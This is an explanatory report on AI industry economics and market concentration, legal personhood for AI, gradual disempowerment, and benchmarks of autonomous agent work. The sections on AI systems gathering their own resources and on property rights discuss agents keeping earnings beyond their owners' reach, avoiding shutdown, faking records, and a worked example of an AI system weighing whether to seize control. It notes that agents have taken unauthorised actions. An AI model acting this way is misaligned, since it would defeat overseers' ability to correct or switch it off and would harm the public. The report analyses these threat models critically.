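Models also have economies of scope, meaning it is cheaper to make several products together than separately. Ten developers who each trained a specialised model from scratch would spend $40 billion in total. One developer could spend $4.5 billion to train a general model and fine-tune it for the same ten uses, at perhaps $50 million per use. This favours general models, but their developers don't have to own the businesses that use them. A hospital can rent a model and fine-tune it on its own records. Korinek and Vipra note that companies usually already have the data they need for fine-tuning.

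### Fierce competition and the risk of tipping

A market tips when it moves from several competing firms to one or a few dominant ones. Korinek and Vipra fear that AI could follow the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets hoping to be among the survivors, and they lost money for years until a shake-out left a few that could charge monopoly prices. Platforms also had strong network effects, so each user benefited when others joined. Korinek and Vipra consider these effects much weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up.

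Korinek and Vipra are more concerned that training costs could outgrow the market. Suppose that each year AI customers pay developers a total of $40 billion beyond running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $4 billion. The market has room for ten developers. If the cost of training triples every year while the market doubles, there is room for six a year later and four the year after. If the market grows faster than the cost of training, there is room for more than ten. They say it is unclear which will grow faster.

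Their own evidence shows fierce competition. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people judge which of two models gave the better answer, the top model had only a 55% chance of beating the second and a 58% chance of beating the fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's company xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding.

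Prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Such low prices cannot last when fixed costs are large. At a price of $60, both firms in the example above would lose $4 billion a year. Fierce competition is weak evidence against tipping, because the platforms also went through years of it before their shake-out.

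Weaker firms dropping out would be a clearer sign of concentration, and a few did in 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important factor in these deals.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Integration can lower prices. If a chip maker charges 50% more than its costs and a cloud company adds another 50%, a developer pays 2.25 times what the computing power cost to produce. A developer that makes its own chips and runs its own cloud, as Google does, avoids both markups and can pass on some of the saving. But an integrated company can also harm rivals that depend on it. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud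 provider while it was building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI.

Integration also extends to the products that customers use. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software, which means many businesses may never compare models. Early access to a model can also give companies in other industries a head start over their competitors, as when OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before its public release.

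### Why firms hoard data

Data is non-rival, like a model's weights, so every car maker could train driving software on the same recordings. Jones and Tonetti explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019) why firms often refuse to share it. Ideas tend to spread when engineers change jobs, but a firm can encrypt its data and control who sees it. It has a good reason to do so, because selling the data could help a competitor replace the firm.

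In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, firms that own the data sell only 13% of it to others. The best level for society, after allowing for people's loss of privacy, is 56%. If consumers own the data instead, they sell 49%, because they earn money from each sale and have no market position to defend. Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers in this example to illustrate their model, so the percentages are not estimates for the US economy.

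Non-rivalry also gives firms a reason to merge. Two hospital networks that combine their scans can train a more accurate diagnostic program than either could alone. In the model, all firms would like to merge into one that covers the whole economy. Hoarding and mergers could therefore leave the benefits of data with few owners, even though sharing data costs almost nothing.

### The data feedback loop

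A firm can also gain an advantage over its competitors using only data from its own customers. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* (2026), firms use data to predict things such as demand, which helps them make better products. Those products sell more, and the extra sales produce more data. A firm with very little data can get stuck, because its product is poor, so it sells little and learns little. Some firms therefore sell at a loss to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp use this to explain free apps, whose users provide data instead of money.

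The loop weakens as data accumulates. Predictions cannot be better than perfect, and some events are impossible to predict. Suppose a bakery forecasts tomorrow's sales by averaging its sales over the past *n* days. If sales vary randomly from day to day with variance *V*, the expected squared error of the forecast is

V(1 + 1/n).

Increasing the records from one day to ten reduces prediction error by 45%, but increasing them from ten days to a hundred reduces it by only 8%, and an unlimited number of additional days would reduce it by just 1% more. Old records also lose value as customers' tastes change. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data used for prediction cannot sustain growth by itself, although data used in research and development can.

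Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, ask when data keeps new competitors out. They distinguish between learning across users and learning within a user. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's journey improves traffic predictions for everyone. A smart thermostat learns the habits of one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch to another brand. In their basic model of two competing firms, the firm that wins the customers in one period keeps winning them, because only that firm continues to learn.

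However, a firm that starts with less data can still win. Suppose an established firm has learned all it can, and its product is worth $120 a year to each customer. An entrant's product is worth $100 a year now and will be worth $130 after several years of learning from customers. Until then, the entrant has to make up the difference with a lower price, even if that means selling at a loss. Hagiu and Wright prove that in this setting the winner is the firm that creates more value over the long run. If both firms treat a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today, the entrant wins if it needs three years to learn and loses if it needs four. To win, it also needs investors who will cover its early losses.

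Hagiu calls many executives' belief that customer data gives them an unbeatable advantage "usually wrong" in an article summarised by Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*. But the advantage can be strong when a product learns both from its users as a whole and from each individual user. People then want to use whatever they expect others to use, since it will improve fastest, and they don't want to switch later to a product that has yet to learn about them. Hagiu and Wright think Google Search probably benefits from this, even though Bing is free to try.

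Forcing the leader to share its data would help its rivals, but it could also discourage firms from offering low prices to win customers in the first place, because they would expect to have to share their data.

### When a small lead in data wins

The size of a data advantage depends on how quickly errors fall as data grows. A common pattern in machine learning is

error = c × D^(−β)

where *D* is the amount of data, *c* is a constant and β measures how much data helps. If β is 0.1, a firm with ten times as much data makes 21% fewer errors, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. With a hundred times as much data it makes 37% fewer. Halving the errors would take about a thousand times as much.

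Jones and Tonetti estimated β from tests of image recognition that used up to 300 million images. Their five estimates ranged from 0.033 to 0.143 and averaged 0.082. At that average, doubling the data reduces errors by 5% to 6%. In the largest test, errors were still falling steadily at 300 million images. The data also has to be relevant. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon that found sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but hardly at all with data on more products in the same category.

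A lower price can offset a large advantage in data. Suppose the market leader has ten times as much data as its rival and gets 7.9% of its answers wrong, while the rival gets 10% wrong. A customer who asks for 100 restaurant tips will get about two more bad ones from the rival. If each bad tip costs her a dollar, she will choose the rival if it charges over $2.10 less for the 100 tips.

A lead of this size can still win the whole market if the product is free. A rival cannot undercut a price of zero unless it pays people to use its product, so most people choose the better one. Search engines are an example.

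The lead is also valuable when mistakes are expensive. A bank that loses $1 billion a year to fraud would save $210 million if a better program prevented 21% of the losses. Small differences in error rates also compound over long tasks. If any failure ruins the job, an agent that fails at 1% of steps completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Reducing the failure rate by 21%, to 0.79%, raises this to 45%.

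Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement in language models. It also improves them slowly, because it has no effect until the next round of training. But developers are running out of good public text, which makes private collections more valuable. Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from their own platforms. In one survey, 79% of US news sites had blocked the software that OpenAI uses to collect web pages.

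Developers can replace some of this material with synthetic data generated by AI models or simulations. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic. Generating synthetic data takes a lot of computing power, so its use shifts some of the advantage from companies with large archives to companies with many chips.

### When compute pays for more compute

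A developer can sell the work that its chips do and use the proceeds to buy more chips. Let *m* be what a dollar's worth of hardware earns in a year after running costs, *s* the share of those earnings that the developer spends on new hardware, and *d* the share of its value that the hardware loses in a year. The value of the developer's hardware then grows each year by

g = sm − d.

The table shows the result if the developer reinvests 75% of its earnings and its hardware loses 30% of its value a year.

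| Earnings per dollar of hardware | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| $0.96 | 42% |
| $0.80 | 30% |
| $0.40 | 0% |
| $0.20 | −15% |

The loop continues as long as the hardware earns more than 40 cents per dollar. It stalls if the developer runs out of customers who will pay enough, or if demand for chips raises their price and each dollar buys less computing power. Rivals can also eliminate the gains by adding capacity and cutting prices. Customers then get more AI for their money, and the developer has little left to reinvest.

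Fast growth alone does not concentrate power, because rivals may grow just as fast. If a leader has $100 billion of hardware, its rival has $50 billion, and both grow by 30% a year, the leader stays twice as large. If a better model lets the leader earn 96 cents a year on each dollar of hardware while the rival earns 80, and both reinvest it all, the leader becomes four times as large after about eight years, but that is a long time to keep the better model. Investors can also give the rival money to catch up, as they did for xAI.

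The formula would also apply to an AI system that controlled its own earnings. With no shareholders to pay, it might reinvest everything and grow by 50% a year instead of 30%. But a company can also choose to pay no dividends, so the AI system would have a modest advantage over human owners who are willing to wait.

An advantage in computing power can also grow through research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better models can build the next ones faster and pull further ahead. They add that this depends on progress not becoming difficult too quickly. Suppose each generation of models lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much work to build as the last, the time between generations falls from 12 months to 9.6 and then to 7.7. If each takes twice as much work, the time rises from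 12 months to 16 and then to 21, which gives followers a chance to catch up.

The research loop also competes with the financial loop for chips. If a developer sells its best model, competitors can buy it and use it in their own research. Keeping the model private would protect the developer's lead but give up revenue. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could make sure outsiders get quick access to the most capable models.

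### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models limit how long a leading developer can charge high prices. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap was four months in May 2026, up from three months in October 2025.

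The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This suggests that some open-weight models do better on public tests than they would on unfamiliar work. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

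A short lead has mixed effects on concentration. If a developer can charge a premium for only four months, it has to recover a $4 billion training cost at $1 billion a month. That is $2 a month per user with 500 million users, and $100 with 10 million. Open-weight models therefore reduce the profits of all closed developers, but they could drive out the small ones first.

Free AI models depend on companies willing to train a model and give it away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. If such companies stopped doing this, the free models would soon be out of date.

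The price differences can be large. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, listed at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, listed at $50, in a test of web page design, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Open-weight models have also begun to compete for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

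Prices have fallen across the whole market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year. Epoch AI estimates a faster, 13-fold yearly drop, or about 92%. The rate varies widely with the task and how it is measured.

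The average price that customers pay per token falls by only 17% a year, because they keep moving to better models. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but its customers leave for newer ones, so it loses most of its earning power within months. A developer at the frontier can therefore keep its revenue up, but only if it keeps paying for new training runs.

Customers can move this quickly because switching is often easy. A business that reaches a model through standard software may only have to change a setting. Switching is harder for a shop whose agent has collected three years of notes about its suppliers and customers, unless the owner can export those notes in a form another agent can use. Korinek and Vipra recommend common technical standards and point out that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from trying a second provider.

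Even if developers make little profit, someone else may make more. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a shop and the chip time for it costs $1 to provide. That leaves $9 to divide.

| AI developers | Chips | Price of the task | Who gets most of the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Plentiful | Near $10 | The developer |
| Many | Plentiful | Near $1 | The shop, or its customers |
| Many | Scarce | Near $10 | Chip makers and owners |

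When chips are scarce, competing developers bid up the price until most of the gain goes to whoever makes or owns the chips. Korinek and Vipra described a market close to this in 2024, in which many developers sold similar models and Nvidia supplied an estimated 98% of the graphics chips in data centres. Cheaper models would not have reduced Nvidia's power in that market, and customers would have gained more from a second large chip supplier.

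## How economic weight could turn into control

A chip maker that collects most of the gains from AI becomes very rich, but its customers can look for another supplier, its staff can leave, and a government can tax it or break it up. Economic advantage turns into lasting control only if these checks stop working. Writers on AI describe three ways this could happen. AI systems might gather resources for themselves until nobody can take them back. A few owners might use AI to free themselves from dependence on workers, customers and voters. Competition might also remove people from one role after another without anyone seizing control.

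### AI systems that gather their own resources

An AI agent that ran a shop and kept the profit for its own purposes would have to earn, hold, spend and reinvest money. People could block each of these steps.

To earn money, the agent has to sell its goods for more than it spends on stock and computing time, and agents' record in real businesses is mixed so far. To keep its earnings, it needs an account that its developer and former owner cannot empty. It also has to keep running, and whoever runs the servers can shut it down. To spend, it needs sellers who will deal with it. A supplier who delivers on credit wants someone to sue if the bill goes unpaid, so an agent with no legal standing would often have to pay in advance. To reinvest, it has to keep renting chips from cloud companies that could refuse at any time. Agents have sometimes taken actions that nobody authorised, but getting past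 a control once is much easier than running a business for years against people who want to stop it.

Legal title would help most with holding money. Anyone with title to property can ask a court to return it if it is taken. Suppose the shop reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year. If there is a 40% chance each year that someone finds the money and takes all of it, the shop's expected value shrinks by 10% a year. If title cuts that chance to 5%, the expected value grows by more than 40% a year. Title also lets an owner borrow against property and sign long contracts. Without title, the agent could pay a person to hold the money, but that person could keep it because they would legally own it.

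### The law at the end of 2026

US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Four states have also banned AI personhood outright: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

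More states are considering similar laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or leading a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). In Kentucky, a state representative wants the law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

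The four existing bans on legal personhood for AI change little in practice, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers says their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person. The bans do not address whether an AI can run a company, which is already a legal person.

The law professor Shawn Bayern described in the 2010s how someone could use that gap. A person forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company would still own its property and could still go to court, but it would have no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many state laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members.

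Delaware is considering a more open version, an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. More than two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in the state, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that an AIC could hold property, take on debts and sue in its own name at the agent's direction. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work with industry, so both are advocates of the plan. They argue that autonomous trade will happen anyway, and that without a legal home it would move offshore and out of the courts' reach.

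Under the draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AIC would still have an owner. This single member would have to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, but would not otherwise have to pay its debts unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate the agent, and the trial would end after 30 months. The agent would therefore make the decisions, but somebody else would own the company and could switch the agent off. It might take some work to identify the people in charge, because the member would have to be a company or other legal entity, not an individual.

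As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. Quinn notes that it would exempt many of the companies' filings from public disclosure. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan. Other governments may move first. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in June. Founders can choose where to register, and in the United States the law of the state where a company is registered generally governs how it runs itself. An Ohio ban on AI directors might therefore not stop a Delaware company with an AI manager from selling to people in Ohio.

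### Would property rights reduce conflict?

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign liability when an AI agent causes harm, and neither is simple. The law could make a registered person accountable for everything the agent does, or it could give the agent itself legal standing. The first option conflicts with the principle that courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner whose only instruction was to make $1 million may have foreseen very little. Under either option, trading partners would also need records of how an agent has behaved, and the agent might be able to erase or fake them. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might license agents for work such as law and finance, or restrict them to approved platforms.

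The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because this would give the systems a reason to keep the peace. If people can shut such a system down or take whatever it has, it has little to lose by fighting them. People know this, so they have a reason to strike first. With property and enforceable contracts, both sides can gain from years of trade, and a fight would put those gains at risk.

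Suppose seizing control is worth 100 to an AI system, trying and failing is worth 0, and living peacefully without property is worth 10. The system does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 10%. If property and contracts raise the value of living peacefully to 50, the system does better by fighting only if its chance is above 50%.

However, wealth might also make the system more likely to win a conflict. AI Frontiers warns that a powerful AI could use the rights to own property and control companies to amass wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. In the example, a system with no property and a 5% chance of winning keeps the peace. If rights then make it rich enough to have a 60% chance, fighting is worth 60 and peace only 50, so the rights meant to prevent conflict have caused it. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on whether property would raise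 the value of peace faster than the chance of victory. Nobody has evidence about this, because no AI system has held property in this way.

Property rights for AI could also help human owners avoid responsibility. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out in an abstract that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them with very little money in each (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If an owner puts each of 1,000 agents into its own company with $10,000, and one agent causes $5 million of damage, the victims can recover only $10,000. They would have been paid in full if the owner had kept all $10 million in one company. Many of the entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Delaware's trial would limit such splitting by checking each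 company's capital and requiring a separate application for every innovation.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose almost any rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, because they expect small concessions to lead to larger ones until people lose power. They want natural persons to control every AI system and courts to be able to read how it reached its decisions. By contrast, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart, so the law can grant some rights and withhold the rest. A state could, for example, require an agent to hold a fund for paying damages without letting it buy land or shares.

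Several prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, fear that AI rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that US law could allow officials to suspend a dangerous system even if it had a right to exist, as long as they saved its weights and current state so that it could be restarted. Alexander and Simon concede that permanent deletion might be harder to justify. Even if the law allowed suspension, a system rich enough to rent servers in many countries would be hard to switch off.

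### Owners who no longer need other people

Even the richest owner today depends on other people. Workers can quit, customers can stop buying, and voters can elect a government that raises taxes. For AI to free a few owners from this dependence, it would have to do most of the work. The owners would also have to earn their income by trading with each other, with other machine-run businesses or with governments. The public would have to lose its political influence, and any rival or later government would have to be too weak to reverse the change.

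Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population as a whole. If that stops being true, a small group could effectively control government policy through its wealth, and ordinary citizens would have nothing to bargain with.

People could lose most of the leverage they get from being able to strike. If the whole economy depends on people's work, a one-week general strike reduces a year's output by nearly 2%. If people do only 5% of the work by value and nothing else depends on it, the same strike reduces output by about 0.1%. A government or an employer could wait that out for months. Votes would still count, but voters would have much less leverage against a government that ignored an election or changed the rules.

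Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth came to about 2% of US output in the late nineteenth century. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk's fortune was already about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. He can imagine AI, chip and application companies together being worth $30 trillion, with some personal fortunes in the trillions. A person with $3 trillion could spend 1% of it, or $30 billion, on lobbying and campaigns every year. Amodei also worries that AI data centres already account for so much of US growth that the government and the technology companies have become reluctant to oppose each other. His own company, Anthropic, would be among the winners. He supports progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

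Money could also buy more and better agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, separate three kinds of advantage: having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. A landlord with a thousand excellent agents could search every lease for unpaid charges and pursue all the tenants at once, while each tenant might have only one cheap agent to find the flaws in a claim. Sharp and colleagues think this inequality differs from older gaps in technology because agents take over whole tasks and compete directly with one another. A rich person could never have supervised a thousand lawyers in a thousand small disputes, but agents might need hardly any supervision. In politics, someone with that many agents could flood a public consultation with submissions.

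In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain so often that small differences in ability add up. If sellers' agents get 2% more out of a household that spends $50,000 a year, the household loses $1,000 a year and may never notice. A platform that did this to 10 million households would gain $10 billion a year.

Tomašev and colleagues describe two people whose assistants both want the same holiday accommodation. The assistants bargain, and one gives way in return for a currency for agents, which it can spend on something its user wants more. This could leave both people better off. But a user with a hundred times the budget could take the better room every time, so the result is only as fair as the distribution of the currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions designed for fairness and markets partly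 sealed off from the ordinary economy. They admit that sealing off such markets is hard because many firms and governments would have to act together.

Agents could also reduce inequality. The tenant in the example may be worse off than the landlord but still better off than before, because she could never have afforded a lawyer. Sharp and colleagues note that returns diminish for many tasks, so a cheap agent may be good enough to compare prices or claim a benefit. Start-ups could also run operations that used to need a large staff. But a cheap agent needs access to the same services as an expensive one, and the banks, cloud providers and software platforms that control those services could favour their own agents or their best customers.

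Owners who needed no workers or customers would still need protection. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what any small group can do. Amodei fears AI weapons partly because they could remove that limit and let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Without an armed force under their control, owners would still depend on a government to protect their property and would have to deal with one another as rivals. So far, the evidence supports only the early steps of this account. A few fortunes are enormous and large companies influence policy, but the economy still needs most people's work.

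### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system disobeys and no owner plans to take over. Their economic argument has six steps:

1. The economy mostly serves people because people have money to spend, and most of them get it by working.
2. AI can eventually replace people at nearly all kinds of work.
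3. Competition pushes firms to adopt AI and to let it make decisions.
4. People's share of spending and decisions falls, so the economy follows their wishes less closely.
5. Governments and culture do not correct this, because the same pressures affect them and economic power influences them.
6. People end up unable to command resources or change the outcome, possibly for ever.

The first step describes today's economy, in which consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and most income still comes from work. But people don't need to work to be customers. Shops compete for pensioners as eagerly as for workers, because pensioners have savings and a legal right to their pensions.

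The second step is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI system could do both. Amodei adds that workers who lose one office job usually move to a similar one, but AI may be learning all of those jobs at the same time. If weak links keep people in some essential tasks, the argument does not get past this step.

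Firms already adopt AI under competitive pressure, so part of the third step is observable. Taxes and rules add to the pressure. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll taxes and insurance, while an agent that does the same work costs $55,000. The firm saves $5,000 by choosing the agent, even though the agent uses resources worth more than the clerk's wages. Expecting AI to take over a job can also make a firm dependent on it. If a hospital stops training radiologists because it expects AI to read the scans, it may have no one else to read them ten years later, however well or badly the AI performs. It is less clear that competition will make firms give up the final say over large decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think firms that insist on human oversight will be too slow to survive, but an owner can review ten major decisions a year without delaying the thousands of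 small ones.

The fourth step can happen while people get richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and people's spending triples. Their spending falls from 70% of output to 21%, and the remaining 79% goes to other purposes, such as building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People live better, but most new factories, power stations and research serve someone or something else. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making some of the goods that people need.

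For the fifth step, Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. The example supports their claim that economic power can spread into politics, but it also counts against them, because governments in many countries eventually taxed and restricted tobacco. They would answer that those governments still depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and that a government served by AI might not.

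### Owners, taxes and consumers

The most direct objection is that people own the data centres, so if AI systems do what their owners want, the 79% of output serves those people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems will act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee them closely. They also argue that competition favours whatever grows fastest. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a quarter of the profits on things that people enjoy, so the second fortune grows by only 15% a year. After 50 years, the first owner has more than eight times as much as the second.

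But the first owner could decide to spend the money in any of those 50 years. For people to lose control, something would have to prevent that decision. The owners might not understand what their systems were doing, or spending might let a rival overtake them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell ordinary machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers take over. In every stable outcome, machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Good inspection could therefore prevent this result. Aligned AI weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does not help people who own no part of the machines.

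Governments could tax the owners and share the money, as several economists propose. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people fed, but they argue that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes need those citizens to be productive and cooperative. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from five AI companies. It could lose the goodwill of every other taxpayer and still collect most of its money, but a threat from one of the companies would be serious. Citizens would also depend on the government for their income, which would give it power over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens.

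Norway had built strong institutions before it found oil, and it remained a stable democracy afterward. This suggests that timing matters, since citizens could secure constitutional limits, or shares that pay them directly, while the economy still needs their work. Shares would be somewhat safer than payments that each new budget can cut, although a government could confiscate them too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, so a state run largely by AI could go further than any oil state has.

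Consumers with money also keep some influence however large the rest of the economy becomes. In the example above, people's 21% of output is worth three times what they spend today, and plenty of firms would compete for it. Firms can do very well serving a tiny share of the market, as watchmakers do. The main threat to consumers' influence is rising prices for scarce goods. A household that spends 5% of its income on energy, and whose income then triples, could manage a tenfold rise in the price of energy, because the same amount would take 17% of its new income. If the price rose sixtyfold, that amount would take all of it.

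People may also let AI shopping agents choose what they buy. Hadfield and Koh warn that if millions of agents favour the same marketplace, or a seller learns to manipulate them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Consumers would still have the money, but producers could no longer judge from their spending what to make.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how far this has gone by measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised.

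## Tests of unaided work and simulated businesses

The share of the economy that people could hand over to AI depends partly on how much work AI can finish without help. Researchers have tested this with freelance projects, programming tasks and simulated businesses, and the results have varied widely.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients once paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000. The average project therefore took about 25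 hours and paid $600.

The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest results, from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the gain may come from a better set-up. The newer models could operate more than 30 desktop programs and work for up to 24 hours on each project, and a second agent criticised their drafts as a demanding client would.

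Some failures are hard to spot. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. A business that used one AI to check another's work would accept a lot of work that a client would reject.

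When Fable 5 succeeds on only 38 of 240 projects, AI is worth most to businesses that already know the work well enough to choose the right projects and recognise a bad result. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, so trying it on all 240 would cost at most $36,000. That would save about $22,800 in freelancers' fees if the 38 successful projects paid the average amount. A client who knew in advance which 38 would succeed could save the same fees for at most $5,700.

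### Time horizons

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours.

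METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs each model six times on every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

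where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon should finish 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who ran ten copies on the same task and kept the best answer would therefore gain only on the tasks with mixed results.

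In METR's early results, models' time horizons doubled roughly every seven months. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached nearly two hours.

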